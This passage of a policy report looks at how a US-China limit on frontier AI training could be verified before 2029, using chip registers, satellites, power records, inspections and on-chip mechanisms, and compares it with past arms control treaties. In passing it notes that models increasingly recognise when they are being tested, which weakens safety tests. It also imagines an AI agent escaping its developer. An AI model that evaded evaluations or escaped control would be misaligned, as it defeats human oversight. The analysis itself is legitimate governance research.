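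A thousand H100 chips, each performing about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and about seven hours to reach 10²². The ceiling is very low by frontier standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP. Published estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2×10²⁵ (20 times the ceiling) and xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5×10²⁶ (500 times). Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

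To enforce the ceilings, each country would have to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. That many chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even with the faster, less precise arithmetic that the draft assumes. But the 120-day deadline conflicts with the timetable in an appendix to the draft, which allows up to two years to find clusters of between 16 and 100 H100s.

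Either country could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council has to approve each visit by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory as long as the United States and China are the only members. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention has no such right of refusal. However, no country has yet used the convention's challenge procedure.

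The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research that would undermine the checks. Governments would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

If a country broke the draft's rules, the others would normally begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. A last-resort clause would let them sabotage or bomb its data centres, and all members would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the same kind of threat to deter a race without a treaty. It is hard to imagine either government signing that clause before 2029, but most of the draft's checks could also be used in a milder agreement.

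### Finding the chips

A chip register lists where each AI chip is and who owns it. Inspectors can compare the register with factory and sales records to find missing chips. The draft would require countries to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. This would reveal companies' customers and expansion plans, but not their models.

Registering new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper for the Existential Risk Observatory comparing eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. They expect this concentration to last for some years. China's effort to build its own chip industry could reduce that concentration.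 The more chips China makes for itself, the more a register would depend on inspectors in Chinese factories.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. A thousand H100s can reach the draft's ceiling in a month, so even a small fraction of these chips would be enough to exceed it.

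A register would be more reliable if inspectors could confirm where the chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method that nobody yet uses to enforce export controls. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay gives the chip's maximum distance from the server. The paper rates this method as not invasive, but rates auditing how much computing power cloud companies give each customer as relatively invasive. It also suggests that export controls could be used to test checks for a later AI agreement. The American rule of 16 November already makes suppliers ask who a data centre's customers are, though Beijing would be unlikely to accept a register that Washington compiled alone.

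Satellites can be used to look for data centres without the host country's permission. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, mainly because the cooling equipment is large. Smaller sites look much more like ordinary commercial buildings. The evidence for this threshold is thin because it comes from one public analysis, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues similarly conclude that sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, that it is uncertain whether sites with 1,000 can be found, and that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

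Electricity records can show a large, steady load that satellite images do not explain. Utilities would have to share the records, but these reveal little about what a company is doing. For the same reason, they cannot prove that a site contains AI chips. According to a 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts. Some factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power in much the same way. The records are most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

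Checking compliance becomes harder if a government is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. The table combines their estimates with the cluster sizes needed to reach various ceilings in 29 days.

| Training ceiling | H100s needed | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|
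| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | uncertain |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | probably, unless a government hides it |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | very probably |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000,000 | almost certainly |

Four of the proposals compared set a ceiling on training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's to 10²⁷ in two others. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would restrict real developers, since Grok 4 exceeded it in 2025, and would be far easier to check than MIRI's. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, giving informants and intelligence agencies more time to notice it.

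### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to distinguish training from ordinary use. A data centre with 100,000 H100s looks the same whether it answers customers' questions all month or performs a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

The simplest way to check compliance is to send inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which add continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception, are not yet feasible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors' access can often replace technology that does not exist yet.

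On-site inspections would be hard for both countries to accept, because OpenAI would have to admit Chinese inspectors to its data centres and DeepSeek would have to admit Americans. The MIRI draft allows fewer foreign inspectors at sites that matter to national security. This would make the agreement easier to sign, but the most worrying sites would have the weakest checks.

Instruments outside the chips could reduce the need for people. Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data than ordinary use does, so inspectors could measure network traffic or require slower connections that make large training runs impractical. They could also measure power. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the current supplied to a single Nvidia H200 while it ran training, ordinary AI use and unrelated work, which is far short of a system that both governments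 would trust across thousands of chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that power readings alone can mistake other work for training, so inspectors could use them only to supplement other evidence.

Engineers could also build functions into chips that report their location, record their work or stop them from running without a valid licence. These would be less intrusive from day to day than resident inspectors, but a function that lets a foreign rival switch off a country's chips is a serious military risk. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that versions secure against a capable state would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones could be ready in months. They saw no significant progress by late 2025 and thought the two-to-five-year estimate still applied. Fitting the functions to existing chips might take another one or two years. If both steps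 took the shortest estimated time, the work would finish around late 2028.

Another approach is for the developer to declare what its chips have computed and for inspectors to repeat some of the computation to see whether the results match. This can confirm a declared training run without taking the developer's word for it, but inspectors need protected access to code and data that companies regard as secret. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster as evidence for such checks, but does not address undeclared chips.

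*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups more than 20 verification methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that together cover the various things inspectors need to establish. The paper also lists open research problems. Several partial checks can be stronger together than any one of them, provided they do not all fail for the same reason.

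If none of these methods gives enough assurance, inspectors can require the operator to turn the chips off and confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the reliable last resort. A shutdown would be extremely expensive because the same chips serve paying customers. A brief halt at a few sites is conceivable, but governments would be unlikely to accept a long one just because their verification tools were not ready.

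### Research and R Street's objection

For large training runs, computing power is a reasonable equivalent of naval tonnage, the measure used to limit battleships in 1922. Chips are physical objects, a few companies make them, and a frontier run occupies many thousands of them for weeks. R Street argues instead that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, and that laboratories that comply therefore look the same as those that don't.

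R Street's argument about capability is stronger, because two models trained with the same number of FLOP can differ greatly in what they can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related point that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, while no comparable method can detect a harmful outcome from an AI system before it happens. An agreement that limits chips and FLOP avoids much of this difficulty, but those quantities are only loosely related to danger.

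The objection is strongest for a ban on research. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s to create about half of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer would usually have to test a new technique on more chips before using it in a frontier model. If those chips were in a monitored data centre, inspectors could review the training code for unfamiliar techniques.

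Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. Both can be used now, and both can reveal things that instruments miss, such as a hidden data centre, the purpose of a project or an order to deceive inspectors. Scher estimates that the number of people able to advance frontier AI is in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. His model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

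These methods intrude on people more than on machines. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression. An engineer who exposed a secret state project in China would also face much greater personal risk than one who reported a company in California, so the MIRI draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Each government would find it hard to promise protection to citizens who had revealed its secrets to the other.

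AI systems may take over much of this research before an agreement begins. A project could then proceed with fewer people and fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because a project needs only chips once AI can do the research. R Street's claim is therefore too broad for today's large training runs, but it could become more accurate.

### Why a compute limit ages

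Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could therefore stay under a fixed ceiling and train a model that once took nine times the ceiling. At that rate, a developer that obeyed a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP could match the original GPT-4 in less than three years and Grok 4 in less than six.

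To keep developers from training the same models, the two governments would have to lower a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP to about 10²⁵ after two years. They would also have to look for smaller sites, because a run that occupies 100,000 H100s for a month at the end of 2026 would need only about 11,000 at the end of 2028. That is close to the size at which satellites stop detecting sites reliably. Better chips would shrink the site further.

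Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of average progress. Another such jump could leave a ceiling on computing too high before the governments noticed.

The research ban in the MIRI draft is meant to slow the rate at which thresholds become outdated. The draft also lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the Executive Council must approve the change for it to last beyond 30 days. A milder agreement without a research ban would have to lower its ceiling regularly. If each limit lasted only a short time, the governments could lower the ceiling at each renewal, but either could refuse to renew.

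A training ceiling also misses some of the ways developers now use computing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and its developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that succeed. The MIRI draft counts this as training, but much of it consists of running the model, so it is harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with its o-series, can also give better answers by using more computing on each question, and none of that computing counts towards the ceiling.

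### Checks on deployment

Public release is the easiest part of deployment to observe. If a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American officials can download and test it the same day. They can often pay for access to test a closed model, but a developer or government may restrict who can buy it, as Washington did with Mythos 5.

For open-weight models, however, detection comes too late to recall the copies. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They accept that governments cannot stop people from using those whose weights are already public and propose only to prevent large modifications. A ban on publishing weights has a good chance of deterring companies, since the developer usually puts its name on the model and its government could not plausibly claim not to have noticed.

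A rule that only models passing a safety test may be released is harder to check. The two governments would need access to each model before its release and would have to trust the test result. Scher notes that models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested, and that nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence about a model's safety than failing one, which can justify holding the model back.

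A company can use a model internally for months, on its own software or research, without any public sign that the model exists. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what the company's chips are doing and perhaps scan the model's instructions and answers for forbidden work. Scher thinks adding AI research to the forbidden subjects would be fairly easy, because many companies already scan for misuse. Proving to a foreign inspector that the scan covers every use would be much harder, and it would expose customers' private data unless software did nearly all of the reading.

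Baker and colleagues describe how methods for checking training could extend to large-scale use. Methods for checking use are still less developed than those for confirming that a new model is in training. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to confirm that a new model is in training than to confirm that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. An agreement that limited only public deployment would be simpler to check, but each government would worry about what the other's companies kept for themselves.

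### What could be ready before 2029

Scher finds that interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence gathering would be easy to introduce, but that checking how chips are used would first need substantial research. With 25 months left, a limit would have to rely mostly on methods that already exist. The table gives a rough judgement for the main kinds of limit, assuming both governments begin preparing in 2027.

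| Limit | Main checks | Ready by the end of 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| No publication of frontier models' weights | public monitoring; records of training size | largely, for publication itself |
| Training ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP or more | satellites, chip registers, resident inspectors | possible, with extensive access |
| Release only after a safety test | shared tests and early access | partly; a pass would remain weak evidence |
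| Training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP | a search for almost all AI chips | unlikely |
| Limits on internal use or research | monitoring of chips, code and staff | unlikely |

The second row depends more on political consent than on new equipment. Inspectors could be in the largest data centres within months if both governments admitted them, but inspections would require agreed procedures for protecting secrets and enough people who understand frontier training. The US-China texts of September 2026 mention neither inspections nor joint trials of verification. Scher and colleagues suggest a hypothetical route to their full agreement that starts with exchanging the locations of data centres and giving notice of large training runs. These steps would let each side check the other's declarations against its own intelligence before accepting a ceiling, though they would not themselves limit AI.

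A political commitment could come sooner, because governments can make a promise without a way to verify it. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons came with no inspections, but it did not require either country to give up much. A promise to stop training larger models would require both to give up far more, and each would have a stronger reason to suspect the other of breaking it.

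## What past arms control agreements show

Rival powers have agreed several times in the past century to limit weapons that they considered vital. Negotiations in the five main cases took from less than three months to six years. One of the five, the 1972 ban on biological weapons, is the clearest example of the risk of relying on promises that nobody can check.

### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned large new fleets. In December 1920, Senator William Borah called for talks on cutting naval construction, and a conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes began it by proposing a ten-year halt in building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922, 86 days after the conference opened.

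The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The three largest navies had to scrap 70 existing or planned ships between them. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage but settled for 60. American codebreakers were reading its delegation's telegrams and knew it would accept the lower figure. Japan also gained a commitment from the United States and Britain not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the Pacific.

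Japan accepted the lower figure because its naval leaders expected to lose an open race against American shipyards, and British politicians feared the same. The United States could have won such a race, but Congress did not want to pay for it. In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, Costlow (2022) concludes that arms control usually confirms decisions governments have already made. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had said he wanted a chance to drop his own building plan, but Costlow also quotes Japanese naval officials who expected a much more intense race if the conference failed. Each government wanted to stop building, and the treaty assured it that the others would stop too.

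The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, but battleships under construction were hard to hide. Italy built cruisers above the 10,000-ton limit and misreported their size. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was terminating the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, almost 15 years after the signing.

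R Street argues that Japan's exit left the other navies organised around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The treaty was only part of the reason the American fleet was weak. According to *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study of agreements between the world wars, public opinion encouraged American leaders to leave the fleet below even the treaty limits. Costlow argues that the treaty helped create this mood, because Congress did not want to pay for ships that the next agreement might scrap. Either way, a country that signs a limit on AI would need to stay ready for the other side to leave.

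### Biological weapons, 1972

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in August 1968 and presented a draft on 10 July 1969. That November, President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme without waiting for a treaty. Until March 1971, the Soviet Union insisted on a single ban that also covered chemical weapons. After it dropped that demand, negotiators finished the text within six months, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972.

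The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1974 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian network that developed biological weapons and eventually employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people. Western governments had suspicions but learned its real size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Its scale had stayed hidden for about 60 quarters, far longer than the seven quarters of hidden cheating that were enough to make restraint collapse in the earlier worked example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

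R Street treats Soviet cheating on biological weapons as a warning about AI. The warning applies better to secret research than to large training runs, which are easier to find. The cheating did little harm to the United States, which had already decided it could do without biological weapons. A secret lead in frontier AI might matter far more, so governments would have greater reason to insist on checks before signing.

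The United States and China would find it hard to add verification to an agreement after signing it. Experts began studying ways to verify the Biological Weapons Convention in 1991, and governments began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would expose companies' secrets without catching violators.

### Missiles, 1972 to 2010

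President Lyndon Johnson proposed missile talks to the Soviet Union in January 1967. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened on 17 November 1969 and produced two agreements, signed on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one. The interim agreement, known as SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. By 1972 the two arsenals were roughly equal, though the Soviet Union had more launchers and the United States had more warheads. Both governments could see that if one built defences, the other would build more missiles.

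Under SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The agreement limited launchers because satellites could see silos and submarines, although warheads do the damage. It did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and both countries went on to deploy missiles with several. A ceiling on training compute would have a similar weakness, since the amount of compute used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is.

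Both governments kept to the launcher limits after the interim agreement expired in 1977. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar in Siberia, which American intelligence found in 1983. A large radar is harder to hide than a laboratory inside a medicine factory. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a whole class of weapons, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It began with a threat in December 1979, when the NATO allies decided to station new American missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate about Soviet ones. Talks opened on 30 November 1981. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the American missiles arrived, and talks did not resume until March 1985.

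The next obstacle was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's missile defence project. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* attributes the breakdown of the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 to the project. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped linking an INF deal to it in February 1987, and he and Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December. Costlow notes that Reagan's approach had barely changed since 1983, while the Soviet leadership had changed. Most of the six years therefore passed before one government wanted a different outcome.

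Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and it was unusual for the Soviet side to give up more. Each country also let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile plants, which the Soviet government would have found unthinkable a few years earlier. The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

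New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. The two countries had discussed a successor to the first START treaty since 2007, because it was due to expire in December 2009. Formal talks opened on 19 May 2009, and Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010. The first treaty had taken nine years to negotiate. The New START negotiators worked quickly partly because they inherited its definitions, data exchanges and 15 years' experience of inspections, whereas no such system exists for AI.

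New START stayed in force for 15 years, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The US State Department still judged with high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Trump has since said that the treaty was "grossly violated".

### After New START

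New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that Trump ignored the offer and demanded a new treaty that included China.

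American and Russian negotiators reportedly discussed an informal six-month extension in Abu Dhabi, but Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said any extension would have to be formal. A few days later, Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as Washington did (Wolf 2026). In late September, Peskov was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time once they did (DeCamp 2026).

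Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in the declaration. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

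The 1985 US-Soviet statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" came two years before the INF Treaty, and the same interval after the Shenzhen summit would end in December 2028. But the five main nuclear powers repeated the statement in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, and no limit followed. Such a statement seems to be weak evidence that a limit will follow unless a leader wants to act on it.

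Trump's refusal of Putin's offer is a bad sign for an AI limit, because the offer only required him to promise not to exceed numbers that both sides said they were already observing. His officials objected mainly that the limits left out China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). An AI agreement with China would cover the main rival, so that objection would not apply. But the episode shows that Trump will let an existing limit lapse while he waits for a better deal.

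### How long agreement took

The table shows the length of the talks separately from the time between the first serious proposal and the start of talks. The earlier period is approximate because deciding which proposal was the first serious one involves some judgement.

| Agreement | First serious proposal | Talks began | Signed | Time before talks | Length of talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | December 1920 | 12 November 1921 | 6 February 1922 | 11 months | under 3 months |
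| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | 10 July 1969 | 10 April 1972 | 11 months | 2 years 9 months |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | January 1967 | 17 November 1969 | 26 May 1972 | nearly 3 years | 2 years 6 months |
| INF Treaty | December 1979 | 30 November 1981 | 8 December 1987 | nearly 2 years | 6 years |
| New START | July 2007 | 19 May 2009 | 8 April 2010 | nearly 2 years | under 11 months |

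Counting from the first proposal, only the Washington treaty was reached within 25 months, the time left before 2029. Talks as long as those on SALT would have had to begin by July 2026 to finish before 2029. Talks as long as those on New START could begin as late as February 2028, but they would need something like the inspection system that New START inherited. The United States and China have not yet agreed to negotiate a limit on AI.

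These durations are a better guide to binding agreements with detailed rules than to political commitments. They also include long periods of deadlock. Negotiators finished the biological weapons ban and the INF Treaty less than a year after Moscow dropped its main condition for each. If Trump and Xi both wanted a limit, they could therefore agree on a short text well before 2029, but the record is little help in predicting when leaders will change their minds.

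### Whether crises speed agreement

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the usual example of a scare that led to cooperation. On 20 June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. On 5 August, they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the 1963 test ban treaty after ten days of final talks, but they had been negotiating since October 1958. They had been stuck on how many inspections would be needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes. The treaty left out underground tests, so it did not need inspectors. The Cuban missile crisis had made the three governments willing to reach an agreement, and the earlier negotiations had shown them which tests they could agree to ban. Governments in a hurry to limit AI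 could likewise choose the restrictions that are easiest to check, such as a ban on publishing the weights of frontier models.

A second case, the parallel US and Soviet nuclear pledges of 1991, is closer to what Trump and Xi might manage. In August of that year a failed coup in Moscow raised fears about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. The pledges involved no treaty or inspectors. Two parallel declarations on AI would count as a formal limit if they contained the same obligation. But in 1991 the Cold War was ending and both armies had less use for the weapons, so the pledges were much easier to make than a promise to halt frontier training would be.

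Other crises have delayed or destroyed agreements:

- In 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing and ended a moratorium that had held since 1958.
- In August 1968 it invaded Czechoslovakia, which delayed the SALT talks by more than a year.

- In late 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise alarmed some Soviet officials, Moscow walked out of the INF talks.
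- In 2022 Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine led Washington to break off its dialogue with Moscow on strategic stability, according to the Arms Control Association.

This list is incomplete, so it cannot show what share of crises lead to limits. It does suggest that the cause of a crisis affects whether limits follow. After the Cuban missile crisis and the Moscow coup, leaders on both sides had reason to fear losing control of nuclear weapons. An invasion gives one government reason to punish the other. An AI agent that escaped its developer and damaged both countries would resemble the Cuban crisis and the coup. A serious attack on the United States using a Chinese open-weight model would probably resemble an invasion, and might lead to sanctions before talks.

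The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face may have had a modest effect by helping to bring about the incident channel that the US and China agreed to in September. That channel is the nearest AI equivalent of the US-Soviet hotline. SALT I, the first agreement to limit missiles, came nearly nine years after the hotline agreement. R Street values the hotline for keeping adversaries in touch during crises and does not credit it with producing treaties.

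### How AI differs from weapons limited before

Private companies develop most frontier AI, whereas armed forces owned the battleships and missiles that earlier agreements limited. Private ownership complicates an agreement, but there is a precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and the American chemical industry supported it. Governments took about 13 years to negotiate and sign it, from 1980 to 1993. The US and Chinese governments can already give orders to their AI companies, so private ownership mostly changes the procedure.

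The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study found that governments limited their navies at least as much to save money as out of a desire for peace. Governments that stopped building battleships cut their spending and gave up nothing they could have sold. A government that limits frontier AI saves little, since investors pay for most of it, and gives up products that people want to buy, so a training limit is harder to accept. Lost sales are less of an obstacle to a rule against releasing models that help build biological weapons, because few customers would miss that ability.

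Software can also be copied. A scrapped battleship is gone, and inspectors watched the INF missiles being destroyed, but nobody can confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model. The closest precedent is the ban on biological weapons, since a laboratory can regrow an agent from a small sample. The Soviet Union broke that ban more thoroughly than any other arms control agreement. Copying makes it much harder to limit existing models, but it matters less for a ceiling on future training runs, which need many physical chips.

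Change was a problem for earlier treaties too. The Washington treaty of 1922 did not count aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons, so Japan designed one below that size, and the powers had to close the gap in 1930. They could wait eight years for a correction because a warship took years to build. A lasting limit on AI would be harder to set because a fixed ceiling on training compute would be badly out of date after two years.

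AI has no agreed unit like naval tonnage, as R Street points out, but the naval powers also had to agree on how to measure tonnage. They excluded fuel and reserve water for the boilers, and British designers then filled part of the *Nelson* class's torpedo protection with water that did not count. FLOP could serve as a similarly imperfect unit for training, so the lack of an agreed unit need not make a training limit harder, though it does make a deployment limit harder.

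In 1930, Greece and Turkey each promised to give the other six months' notice before ordering or starting to build a new warship, because their ships and coastlines were so different that they could hardly calculate a fair ratio between their fleets. The United States and China could similarly notify each other of large training runs, though that would not itself limit AI.

AI is easier to limit than warships in one respect, because a ceiling on new training runs would let companies keep every model and chip they own, whereas the naval powers had to scrap ships they had already paid for.

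### How far the cases can be trusted

Five agreements are a small sample, and four of them depended on Washington and Moscow. Three followed a change in what Soviet leaders would accept, which is little evidence of what Xi would accept. Agreements between governments with decades of practice in nuclear diplomacy may also be a poor model for the US and China, which have held two confirmed rounds of AI talks.

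People also remember these cases because they succeeded, while other talks failed. In 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union suspected a plan to preserve the American lead, and the proposal failed. Beijing could see a freeze on frontier training the same way. The United States, Britain and Japan met again in Geneva in June 1927 to limit cruisers and gave up after six weeks. NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed troop cuts in central Europe from 1973 to 1989 without reaching an agreement. Some forecasters use an average of past negotiating times, which leaves out talks like these and makes agreement look quicker and more likely than it was.

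Even successful agreements can be used to argue for or against an AI treaty. Supporters can cite the Washington Naval Conference, which took 86 days, and opponents can cite Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that violated the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study, the interwar pacts offered "historical precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument". The cases are more useful for identifying what made a limit possible than for estimating the probability of another.

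## Legal forms, past US-China agreements and the calendar to 2029

Trump can commit the United States to a limit on frontier AI in four ways, only two of which need a vote in Congress. The legal form largely determines how long approval takes, but whether a company such as OpenAI has to obey depends mostly on the powers Congress has given the government.

### American approval procedures

A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 attend. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026), so at least 11 Republicans would have to support a treaty even if every Democrat did. A treaty can pass under divided government, as in 1988, when a Senate with a Democratic majority approved Ronald Reagan's INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. But senators can attach conditions, and the president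 cannot ratify the treaty unless he accepts them, according to Mulligan's guide for Congress, *International Law and Agreements* (2023). China might reject the treaty if those conditions included tighter chip controls.

Congress can instead approve an executive agreement through ordinary legislation, which needs a simple majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans could be enough. Congress approved the SALT I interim agreement this way in September 1972, four months after Richard Nixon signed it. It also asked him to seek a later treaty that would not leave American strategic forces inferior to Soviet ones. A Congress worried about losing the American lead in AI could make a similar demand. The Justice Department concluded, in an opinion reproduced on the Medical and Public Health Law Site, that Congress can authorise the president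 to change US obligations even under an existing arms control treaty.

The president can also conclude an executive agreement alone, using his constitutional powers or authority that an earlier law gives him. The 2020 trade deal with China took this form. A non-binding political commitment needs no legal authority, but Mulligan notes that it leaves existing law unchanged. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report significant non-binding agreements to Congress, so lawmakers would see the text of an AI commitment. To block it, they would have to pass a law, which Trump could veto.

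A treaty needs extra votes, but it would protect Beijing less than that requirement implies, because Trump's successor could probably withdraw without asking the Senate. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty this way, and Trump left the INF Treaty.

### Whether the arms control statute covers AI

One American law could prevent a president from concluding an executive agreement alone. The law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *22 U.S.C. § 2573*, forbids certain actions that would oblige the country to cut or cap its military forces or its armaments by enough to matter militarily, except by treaty or under new legislation from Congress.

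A model that a company sells to the public is probably not an armament of the United States. A promise to keep such models' weights private would leave the armed forces free to use them, so the statute would hardly apply. A ceiling on every training run is a harder case, because the Defense Department uses commercial models on classified systems and a model like Mythos could help it attack an enemy's networks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict both military and civilian training, so it would fall under the statute much more clearly than a ban on publishing weights.

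The statute has two gaps. It applies to actions that "obligate" the United States, so it does not cover a political commitment, which creates no legal obligation. It also covers only actions taken under an Act of Congress, so a president could claim to be using his own constitutional powers. Congress would dispute that claim, but courts often avoid ruling on such disputes between the branches. A president who wanted a training ceiling to last would be safer asking Congress to vote on it.

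### Authority over private developers

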